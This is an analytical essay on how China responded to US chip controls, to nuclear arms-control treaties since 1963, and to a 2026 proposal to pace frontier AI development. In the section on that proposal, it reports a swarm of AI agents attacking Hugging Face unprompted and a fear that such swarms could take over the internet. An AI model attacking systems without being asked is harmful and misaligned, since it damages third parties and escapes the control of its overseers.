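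Some Chinese controls would have come anyway. Between 13 and 19 October 2026, the ministry and other agencies published a package that included proposed limits on exporting 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The package would have looked like a reply to the November rule on remote access if they had published it five weeks later.

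The ministry did announce export controls on advanced humanoid robots on 30 November, two weeks after that rule. But The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes them as retaliation for American limits on robots in July. It also quotes Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks China is systematically placing controls on technologies in which its firms have a key role. Washington imposes restrictions so often that almost any Chinese measure will fall within a few weeks of an American one.

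### A clearer case in June 2026

The best example of a warning that China carried out concerns a Pentagon list of companies, not chip controls. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and others to its list of firms that it says support China's military. The list does not impose broad sanctions by itself, but companies on it can lose American military contracts and research money (Avcıoğlu 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*).

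Five days later, the commerce ministry said that if Washington did not treat Chinese firms fairly, Beijing would "inevitably retaliate resolutely and forcefully" (Reuters' *China 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against top Chinese tech firms* (2026)). On 22 June it banned exports of dual-use items to ten American companies. A ministry spokesperson called the ban a response to the Pentagon's list (Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026)). The ban also applies to people in third countries who might pass on Chinese goods, so Beijing again used a method it condemns when Washington uses it.

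The ten companies included two central to American plans for a domestic rare-earth industry, but China left out Nvidia and the other big chipmakers. Hu Xinyue, an analyst in Singapore, said Beijing had chosen targets that would hurt somewhat "without touching the most sensitive nerves" in the relationship, according to NTU's *Beijing restricts exports to US rare earth, defence firms* (2026). The action was fairly mild, even though it followed one of the strongest warnings in this record.

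### What followed the November 2026 rule

The November rule hurt Chinese AI companies far more than the Pentagon's list did, and the commerce ministry had an easy way to carry out its threat of countermeasures. Its suspension of the minerals ban was due to expire on 27 November, and the ban would have returned if the ministry had done nothing.

On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension for two months, from 28 November to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) states that the suspension covers only the clause of the 2024 notice that imposes a general ban on selling these minerals to the United States and stricter checks on graphite. The clause that bans dual-use exports to the American military has stayed in force throughout. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation,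 told VOA that exporters also still need ordinary licences.

The extension was also deliberate and substantive. The day before, Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Shortly after the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

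Beijing had begun extending parts of the truce before the rule came out. On 9 November the commerce ministry prolonged its suspension of export controls on 16 American companies, citing an agreement from the latest trade talks (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). It did the same for some companies on the unreliable entity list. So Beijing probably intended to keep allowing mineral exports too, and the new rule didn't change that.

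There are several plausible reasons for this restraint. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says China is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move goes further. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which quotes him, adds that Xi has purges to deal with before a major party congress in 2027. Days after the summit, Trump had helped Jensen Huang, who favours selling chips to China, return as head of Nvidia. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Beijing found this very reassuring.

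The American rule is also only starting to take effect. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and Washington will consider their requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, and it can reasonably say that it doesn't yet know whether Washington will.

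The truce can't be the whole explanation, because it was also in force in June, when China retaliated. That response took 14 days, and by 4 December only 18 days had passed since the November rule, so a small countermeasure could still come. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, the bill to align allies' equipment controls, would probably be "a pretty big red line for China".

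### Whether stronger words came before stronger action

The wording of the warnings did not help much in predicting what China did. The ministries promised "necessary measures" or "all necessary measures" over ZTE in 2018, Huawei in 2019 and 2020, Nvidia's modified chips in 2023 and the affiliates rule in 2025. China took no visible action in two of those cases and announced its most powerful controls in another. The most explicit warning over a chip control, in November 2026, has so far led to no action. Translators may also have introduced some of the differences in wording shown in the table.

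The most ominous warning came in a *People's Daily* commentary on 29 May 2019, while Washington was cutting off Huawei. It hinted that China could withhold rare earths and ended with a phrase that roughly means "don't say we didn't warn you" (勿谓言之不预), which the paper had also used before China's wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. China did not impose major new controls on rare earths until April 2025, when it was responding to tariffs.

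That phrase alarms people because Chinese warnings have been informative before wars. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), by Alice Miller and Paul Godwin, a scholar of the Chinese military, examines official statements and press commentary from past crises. It covers crises in which China used force, in Korea in 1950, against India, against the Soviet Union in 1969 and against Vietnam, as well as crises in which it held back, such as the American escalation in Vietnam in the 1960s.

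Godwin and Miller found that Beijing raised its warnings in steps, from routine protests to statements by more senior bodies and more authoritative commentary. If the other side carried on, Beijing went from hinting at force to threatening it more openly. A careful reader could therefore follow a crisis by watching who was speaking and how explicit they were.

The chip disputes don't follow this pattern very well. China announced the minerals ban of 2024 and the rare-earth controls of 2025 after ordinary ministry statements, with no visible escalation to warnings from higher authorities. Xi had personally warned Biden in April and November 2024, but China announced the minerals ban in December, the day after a new US control. This is probably because a government that wants to avoid a war has good reason to give clear notice, while notice of a minerals cutoff mostly gives the other side time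 to stockpile.

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe studied how such warnings affect Chinese public opinion of the government in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). They ran two survey experiments with Chinese internet users about territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other selectively reminding people of recent events. Different respondents read different versions of what the government had said and done, then rated its performance.

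Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But vague threats that the government didn't carry out raised approval. Approval also rose when respondents read that China was holding back now to succeed later, or that it had suffered a history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers.

"Necessary measures" is a very vague threat. If these results apply to chips, the ministries can please the public with the warning and lose little by not acting on it. They would also benefit from explaining inaction as patience, as Chinese scholars did in November. The results may not fully apply, because people care more about islands than about data-centre licences. Respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their government, but that matters less here because it should affect every version of the story about equally.

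The ministry acted after five of the nine warnings, so ignoring them would still be dangerous. But nine cases are too few for a precise forecast. Even if the cases were independent and equally likely to lead to action, five out of nine would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 21 to 86 percent. The cases are not independent, because the same officials were learning from one to the next.

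### Turning down the H20 and H200

Beijing's purchasing policy differs from the other evidence because it burdens China's own companies. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", hidden ways of controlling or tracking the chip remotely. Nvidia denied there were any. The authorities then pressed Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

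When Washington began licensing the H200, the Chinese government again encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap imports of advanced AI chips, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

The ministries' complaints that the United States is denying China chips can be consistent with the government telling companies not to buy the ones on offer. A buyer who thinks its supplier might cut it off at any moment has a good reason to refuse, and Howard Lutnick had said openly that he wanted Chinese developers to be hooked. If Beijing believed him, turning down the chips was sensible, and it could still object to Washington deciding which chips China may have.

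To explain its suspicion, the regulator also pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. Beijing has therefore already cited tracking as a reason not to buy the chips, and tracking is a milder version of the built-in meters that some people suggest a coalition could use to monitor a pause.

Fear of dependence does not fully explain Beijing's actions, though. While the government discouraged purchases at home, Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the rented share at roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to them. Miller puts it at a fifth in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. Either share is large, and Washington could cut off this supply with a single rule, which it later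 did. If Beijing had worried about dependence above all else, it would have tried to stop the renting too.

The combination makes more sense if Beijing was also protecting its chipmakers. Chinese developers could train their best models on Nvidia's chips in Malaysia or Japan, while Huawei and its rivals kept more of the domestic market. The phrase "unless absolutely necessary" also fits this explanation, since it allows an exception for companies that can't manage without American chips. Beijing may also have been holding out for something better, as the Congressional Research Service suggested about the H20.

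If the US offered China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, Beijing's response would help distinguish these motives. Beijing should discourage companies from buying them if it mainly fears dependence, but allow the purchases if it was bargaining for better chips. Trump said in November that he might allow such sales in two or three years, but the chips will no longer be the most advanced by then, so Beijing's response may not reveal much.

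The refusal is therefore consistent with the charge of containment, but it isn't strong evidence that Beijing believes the charge. It is better evidence that China will accept slower progress in AI for the sake of independence. That choice was easier, though, while companies could rent the chips they weren't supposed to buy, and they have had less chance to do so since November. If the government still discourages purchases of the H200 after Chinese developers have felt the shortage, the evidence will be much stronger.

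### How far Chinese chips have replaced American ones

CSIS estimates that the chip programme China launched in 2014 and 2015 has received about $150 billion in public money. Domestic sources were meant to supply 70 percent of China's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied around 30 percent. Officials had spent decades pressing Chinese customers to give up foreign chips, with little success.

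The controls gave those customers a reason of their own to switch. Before the controls, Chinese firms made 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. Their share rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. It has reached 40 percent in equipment for etching and thin-film deposition, two important steps in making a chip. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

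China also seems to be shifting to domestic AI chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of a chip it says is comparable to Nvidia's H20.

Much of the new equipment, however, goes into factories that make older kinds of chip. And market share measures how far China has replaced American chips, but not how good the replacements are. Washington bans Nvidia's best products from the Chinese market and Beijing discourages the rest, so a Chinese chipmaker can win half of that market even if no one would choose its chips over Nvidia's.

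Training frontier models is a harder test. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is using Huawei's, according to Anews. But Zhipu, which also works with Huawei, is behind schedule on its next flagship model. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

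Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" (*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). He said the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, remained a bottleneck. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

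Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington strictly enforced its limits on renting and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences, American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 if it grew quickly. A coalition that withheld chips in 2027 would therefore have a great deal of power over Chinese developers, but by 2030 it might have much less.

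### What Beijing gave up in the truce and what it kept

The truce is the best evidence on whether Beijing believes its accusation or uses it as a bargaining tool. In return for American concessions, China suspended the rare-earth controls and the minerals ban, and Xi stopped complaining about chips in public. China has treated its countermeasures, and to some extent its complaints, as things it can trade, which is what we'd expect if they were bargaining tools.

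Beijing kept pursuing self-reliance even as relations improved and Washington loosened its controls. In early 2026, a few months after the Busan truce, it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. China wanted its own chip industry before the US restricted anything, so the controls are not the only reason for this. But telling companies to pass up better chips during a truce is hard to explain as only a negotiating tactic. It makes more sense if officials think the supply could disappear again.

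This is a belief about what the United States *can* do, so China's conduct fits Tan Tieniu's lesson from the ZTE ban better than Xi's broader charge. A coalition might persuade Beijing to suspend a countermeasure by offering good terms, as happened at Busan. But an offer to restore chip sales after a pause might not tempt officials who have already told companies to avoid chips they were free to buy.

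## How China treated earlier arms limits led by other powers

The United States has withheld chips from China without offering to limit itself. A coalition that also stopped its own AI training would be different. The closest precedents for that come from nuclear arms control, where states with more advanced weapons proposed limits that bound them too. China denounced one such treaty in 1963 and tested its first atom bomb the next year. In the 1990s it joined two others, and later it helped impose limits on North Korea.

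### The test ban of 1963

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. All three had already tested many bombs, but China had not yet tested any. It later exploded its first bomb on a tower in the desert, which the treaty would have forbidden.

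The Soviet Union had also stopped helping China. By China's account, Moscow abandoned an agreement on weapons development in June 1959. A year later it gave notice that it would withdraw more than 1,300 experts within a month and stop supplying many important items of equipment, according to a *People's Daily* statement quoted in Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963). China was hearing about an arms limit from a government that had recently cut off its supplies. A coalition that proposed an AI pause after years of chip controls would be in a similar position.

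In a statement on 31 July, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", according to Taiwan Review, a hostile source but one that quotes the statement at length. The government accused the three powers of trying to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and restrain the countries they threatened. Its main argument was that the treaty dealt with ending tests separately from banning nuclear weapons, so the three powers could legally keep making, stockpiling and using them.

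In the statement, China was at least as angry with Moscow as with Washington, and accused the Soviet government of betraying its own people and allying with the United States against China. According to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963), China also quoted a Soviet diplomat as saying in 1962 that a partial ban would give the West a military advantage, because the Americans could keep improving their weapons through underground tests. Moscow replied that science moves fast and "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today".

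Premier Zhou Enlai explained the objection more clearly to visitors from Kenya that September, saying that the three powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they already had the essential data (*Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)*, 1963, Wilson Center Digital Archive). He said a country without the bomb could either sign, giving up its right to one while still facing nuclear blackmail, or refuse and be called a warmonger. The same objection would apply to an AI pause that locked in an American lead.

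China also made a counter-proposal, which Zhou (1963), in *Letter to All Government Heads*, sent to other governments on 2 August. Every country would promise not to use, make, test, stockpile or trade nuclear weapons, and would destroy the existing ones and disband the organisations that developed them. As first steps, governments would:

- dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad
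- set up nuclear-free zones in Asia and the Pacific, Central Europe, Africa and Latin America
- stop exporting and importing nuclear weapons and the data for making them
- end all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

A conference of all the world's heads of government would discuss the plan.

China's nuclear disarmament plan would have required it to close its own weapons programme if every country had agreed. But China could be fairly sure that they wouldn't, because the plan required the United States to give up its foreign bases before any country had destroyed a bomb at home. Washington called the plan sweeping and unrealistic, and Moscow called it propaganda. The CIA survey attributes the plan to Beijing's worry about being isolated in opposing a popular treaty. Five days before China issued the statement proposing it, a senior Chinese official, Guo Moruo, had said it would not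 be long before someone broke the nuclear monopoly.

China's charge that the treaty was aimed at it was useful propaganda, but it was also partly true. In mid-July President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to prevent a Chinese bomb or accept American action to do so. Khrushchev showed little interest. Harriman said publicly that Khrushchev expected China to need "a long, long time" to build a nuclear force of any importance. In August the State Department dismissed the charge of collusion as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

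China exploded its bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, again called the treaty a fraud and said that China was building nuclear weapons to break the nuclear powers' monopoly and eventually eliminate all such weapons. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," it said of those powers. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also proposed another world summit, but the first step would now be a promise by nuclear and soon-to-be nuclear powers not to use the weapons. This was a much smaller request than closing every foreign base, and China could now make it as a nuclear power.

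China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty gave the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union no means of stopping it, because the ban applied only to countries that joined. China would have more to object to in an AI pause enforced by a coalition, because the coalition would penalise countries that stayed out.

### Joining the nuclear treaties in the 1990s

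The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers and requires all other members to promise not to acquire one. China's 1964 test put it in the favoured group, but it still criticised the treaty as discriminatory for more than two decades before joining in March 1992.

Sha Zukang, who led China's delegation to the 1995 conference on extending the treaty, described this change in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). He said Beijing had seen no reason to join because other countries had negotiated the treaty before Communist China joined the United Nations, while Western governments were sanctioning China and trying to encircle it. In his account, Deng Xiaoping then opened China to the world, and the superpowers started agreeing to reduce their own weapons. "China is a big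 country," Sha said. "We should at least show our willingness."

In 1995 the NPT's members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. Sha had spent years working with the Americans for an indefinite extension. When he reached New York, he learned that Beijing had decided to support only a 25-year extension, and he says he got the decision reversed with three arguments. First, many of the countries sponsoring an indefinite extension were developing countries friendly to China, so opposing them would be "politically wrong". Second, a 25-year limit might encourage other states to use the time to prepare to build a bomb. Third, the sponsors already had a majority, so China would lose anyway.

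Sha told this story 21 years later, gave himself the leading role, and misdated China's accession to 1993. But if the outline is right, China nearly took the other side, and the number of developing countries in favour helped to change its position. A coalition made up only of rich countries that supply chips could not point to such support.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) is stricter than the 1963 treaty because it bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the earlier treaty allowed. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a paper from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, this was the first major multilateral disarmament treaty for which China took part in the negotiations from beginning to end. Towards the end of the talks, held in Geneva, China insisted on protection against abuse of on-site inspections. It also insisted that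 every country capable of testing join before the treaty took legal effect.

China did fairly well on both. An inspection needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, and the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, including India, Pakistan and Israel. China had also wanted to keep the right to explode nuclear devices for peaceful purposes, such as engineering, but settled for a clause that lets a review conference consider the question every ten years. It gave up a claim based on economic development when it had enough other reasons to sign, which may be relevant to anyone negotiating a pause.

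China kept testing nuclear weapons while it negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) both announced a test on 8 June and supported a test ban. China tested again on 29 July and declared a moratorium from the next day. In a statement circulated by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, the government said it had built a lean and effective force for self-defence. China signed the treaty on 24 September, right after the United States. By 2025 neither country had ratified it, so it had never taken legal effect.

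### Why China changed its position

Scholars explain the change in different ways. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes a tradition of arms control that China developed as the weaker party in its nuclear relationship with the United States. In this tradition, China protects its military modernisation, puts building capabilities ahead of reassuring rivals, and values secrecy. On this view, China joined treaties when they no longer threatened its weapons programme.

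CISAC attributes China's decision to sign more to a desire to cooperate. It agrees that an effective nuclear force made signing easier, but adds that China wanted to keep up with an international trend and needed a peaceful environment for economic growth. Sha puts more weight on China's standing, especially among developing countries.

The timing of the last tests favours Wu's explanation, since a government that mainly wanted to please world opinion would have stopped earlier, given that its tests drew protests from countries it was courting. But the explanation doesn't easily account for China accepting a treaty that left the United States so far ahead. The Americans had carried out more than a thousand tests and China about 45, so a complete ban preserved the advantage in data that Zhou had complained about in 1963. China accepted the ban anyway, under what a negotiator recalled in China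 Daily (2014) as great pressure from Washington. It probably signed because it wanted international standing and its arsenal allowed it to stop testing.

### Limits on other countries

China has also voted to deny technology to another state. It supported Security Council Resolution 1718 in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in goods useful for nuclear weapons and missiles. China voted for each further round of sanctions through December 2017, including limits on North Korea's coal exports and oil imports. So China doesn't object in principle to a group of states withholding technology to enforce a limit. It had condemned the nuclear monopoly in 1963, but by 2006 it was a recognised nuclear power and didn't want a neighbour to have the bomb.

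China could also veto any resolution, and in May 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing an American draft that followed new missile launches. UN experts had also reported smuggled coal moving through Chinese waters. The precedent is encouraging for a pause that China helps to enforce on others, but it is much less useful to a coalition trying to impose a pause on China, which could veto any Security Council resolution.

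The Missile Technology Control Regime is closer to that case. Seven Western-aligned governments, including Japan's, set it up in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They did not invite China, which objected to rules it had no part in writing. In June 1991 the United States sanctioned Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan and restricted exports of satellites and fast computers to China. China promised to follow the group's guidelines, and in early 1992 the United States lifted the sanctions.

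The bargain broke down in 1993, when Washington imposed sanctions again over further transfers to Pakistan. China made a new promise in 1994, published its own missile export controls in 2002, and applied to join the group in 2004, but the members did not admit it. Withholding computers had helped to get a concession, but that concession covered missile exports and left China's own missiles alone. An AI pause would limit what China built for itself, and Chinese officials who remember 2004 could doubt that compliance would earn them a place in the coalition.

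### Four possible conditions

The table compares these cases with two other proposals that China rejected after it had the bomb.

| Limit | What China already had | Its part in writing it | Its response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No bomb | None | Refused |
| Five-power nuclear conference, 1971 | A small arsenal | Invited to the talks | Refused |
| NPT, joined in 1992 | An arsenal the treaty recognised | None | Joined |
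| Missile export guidelines, from 1992 | Missiles of its own | None | Promised to comply, under sanctions |
| CTBT, 1996 | A force it called effective | Full | Signed, did not ratify |
| Sanctions on North Korea, 2006 to 2017 | A recognised arsenal | Full, with a veto | Voted in favour |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons, 2017 | An arsenal it would have to give up | Invited to the talks | Stayed away |

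Four conditions could explain when China accepts an arms limit: it already has the capability being restricted, it helped write the rules, the rules bind everyone equally, or refusing would isolate it. Each explanation has at least one counterexample.

Even after China had the bomb, it did not automatically join arms talks led by other powers. In 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a conference of the five nuclear powers. China rejected the idea in a statement circulated by the United Nations, arguing that a few nuclear countries had no right to call such a conference over the heads of the majority, and citing the 1963 treaty as a warning. China's arsenal was then still small, so China may accept limits only once it considers its capability sufficient. That fits what the government itself said in 1996. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms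 Control?* describes a current position that also fits, with China enlarging its arsenal and refusing to consider cuts before the United States and Russia make them. But outsiders would struggle to tell in advance what Beijing considers sufficient.

China helped draft the CTBT and changed its terms. But a role in the drafting was not essential for China to join a treaty, because it joined the NPT on terms that others had written 24 years earlier.

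Equal terms don't explain which nuclear treaties China has supported. It accepted the NPT, which favours the countries that tested early, and stayed away from the talks on the 2017 treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for every country that joins. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) says China "shares the spirit" of the ban, which is close to what Zhou proposed in 1963. But China seems to have lost interest in the idea once it had nuclear weapons of its own to give up. If China responded to a pause by proposing that all countries give up advanced AI together, a coalition shouldn't assume that China would accept those terms itself.

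Isolation probably helped to bring China into the NPT and to decide how it voted in 1995. It didn't get China to join the test ban in 1963, which governments around the world welcomed, or the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, which 122 countries voted for after China boycotted the negotiations.

The stricter form of the first condition fits the seven cases best. China has accepted limits on its own weapons only when they left it a force it considered sufficient. Its role in drafting the limits and its fear of isolation affected the timing and the terms. I hesitate to treat this pattern as a general rule, because most of the acceptances came in the 1990s, when relations between the major powers were unusually good.

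### Where the comparison with AI fails

Chinese companies already train AI models not far behind the best American ones, so a pause would catch China at a stage somewhere between the equivalent of having no bomb, as in 1963, and that of having an effective nuclear force. China could stop nuclear testing after far fewer tests than the United States because a small arsenal can deter a much larger one. Nobody knows whether there is a level of AI capability that would similarly be enough against a stronger rival. If a modest lead in AI keeps growing, or decides other contests, no Chinese government could be confident that it had enough, and the condition for accepting limits that best fits the nuclear record might never be met.

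AI chips are also a commercial input, so giving them up would hurt a country's shops, hospitals and software companies in a way that giving up nuclear explosions would not. That gives a coalition more power over China than the three nuclear powers had in 1963, but it also gives Chinese companies and consumers a reason to share their government's anger. Beijing's arms control white paper of November 2025 already covers both AI and technology controls in a chapter on emerging fields, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*.

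An AI pause would also be harder to verify than a nuclear test ban. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive material, so other countries can often detect one from far away. China has accepted monitoring stations on its own territory, five of which gained certification within one year, according to CGTN's *China plays bigger role in nuclear nonproliferation*. Even after finding a large data centre, other countries can't tell from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. They would need inspectors inside or meters in the chips. Inspections were one of the two points China fought hardest over in Geneva, and it is already wary of tracking functions in chips.

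## China's response to proposals to limit or slow AI

No government has formally asked China to join a pause on frontier AI, so China has given no official answer. The closest evidence is the Chinese reaction to an essay that the head of a leading American AI company published in September 2026. He called for slowing AI development, cooperating with China, and withholding chips from it. Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars responded within days. They discussed his motives and the chips at length but said almost nothing about whether AI should slow down.

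### The terms China had already set

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington extended its chip controls to the modified chips that Nvidia had designed for China. Officials must have drafted the document before that extension, but by then China had been subject to the October 2022 rules for a year, and two clauses look like objections to them. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI.

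Spokespersons still use this wording. In November 2026, Mao Ning closely followed the first clause when she objected to ideological lines and "exclusive groupings" in an American-led agreement on AI supply chains.

China also says in the initiative that AI should always remain under human control, and it supports discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI. So China accepts international rules for AI. But it objected in advance to rules that a smaller group of countries writes and enforces by withholding technology, which is roughly how a coalition-enforced pause would work.

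Premier Li Qiang presented a longer action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Much of it concerns spreading AI more widely, including by building data centres and helping poorer countries to use them. It also covers safety, including risk assessments, testing and sharing information about threats. Li warned at the conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which followed in July 2026. At that month's conference, Xi called for "extensive international cooperation", as quoted in a question listed in UK Parliament's *Oral questions* (2026).

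China is also promoting these ideas at the United Nations. In August 2026 the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs addressed a UN meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an, with the UN's deputy secretary-general in the audience (Sun 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*).

Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan proposes a limit on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. Both favour giving more computing power to more countries. A coalition that asked for a pause would therefore be asking China for something neither document includes, although the coalition could start from the clause on human control.

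### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) said that AI companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

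His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that they comply.

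Amodei was asking for less than the people who want a pause. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a November 2026 sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

He was harsher about China. He wanted Washington to withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. He also wanted to stop unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's output). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as the Biden administration had. He believed these measures, if carried out well, would "widen America's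 lead significantly" for three to five years.

Yet he also wrote that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". The two demands make sense together from an American point of view. If a company in California slows down while its Chinese rivals don't, it loses some of its lead, so it can slow down without falling behind only for as long as the lead lasts. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts this constraint. Withholding chips from China extends the lead, which gives American companies more time to work on safety.

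Anthropic had made a similar argument in an earlier policy paper about AI leadership in 2028. It said that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they tightened the chip controls and stopped distillation, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

The same reasoning looks much worse from Beijing. China would lose chips whether or not it slowed down, since the purpose of withholding them was to keep it behind. Amodei wrote in his November summary of the plan that the United States should pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could fairly ask what China would get in return. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked a reporter that week, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation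 look like?"

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the American lawyer Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must offer a better one. He still wants Washington to threaten to throttle China's AI development, but only to get a deal that binds both countries.

### Who replied, and to what

The table lists the Chinese responses by the speaker's rank. It includes only what the press reported from the minister's article and the two editorials.

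| Speaker | Date in September | Main complaint | On slowing AI | On cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Yixin, minister of state security | 13 | Foreign AI threatens China's security | None | None |
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | 14 | Fearmongering and confrontation | None | All parties should promote AI together |
| China Daily editorial | 14 | The plan is self-serving and excludes China | Doubts the motive | Wants talks with Washington |
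| Global Times editorial | 13 | Containment | Calls safety a surface appearance | None |
| Analysts and scholars in Global Times | 13 to 16 | Containment and commercial interest | Doubt that American companies mean it | Several want it |

Chen is the most senior of them, but he was probably not answering Amodei. His article appeared on social media on Sunday 13 September, within about a day of the essay. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. But most of the reported passages concern espionage and hacking. He cited the abilities of American models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and warned that foreigners could now find software vulnerabilities "at scale" and use them against China's critical infrastructure.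 He also worried that hostile forces could use AI to harm China's "political, institutional, and ideological security".

The article is therefore better evidence of what a Chinese security minister fears than of what he thinks about a slowdown. Someone with these fears might welcome a slowdown by American companies, but he would have much less reason to want Chinese companies to slow down too, because he would need strong Chinese models to find the same vulnerabilities first.

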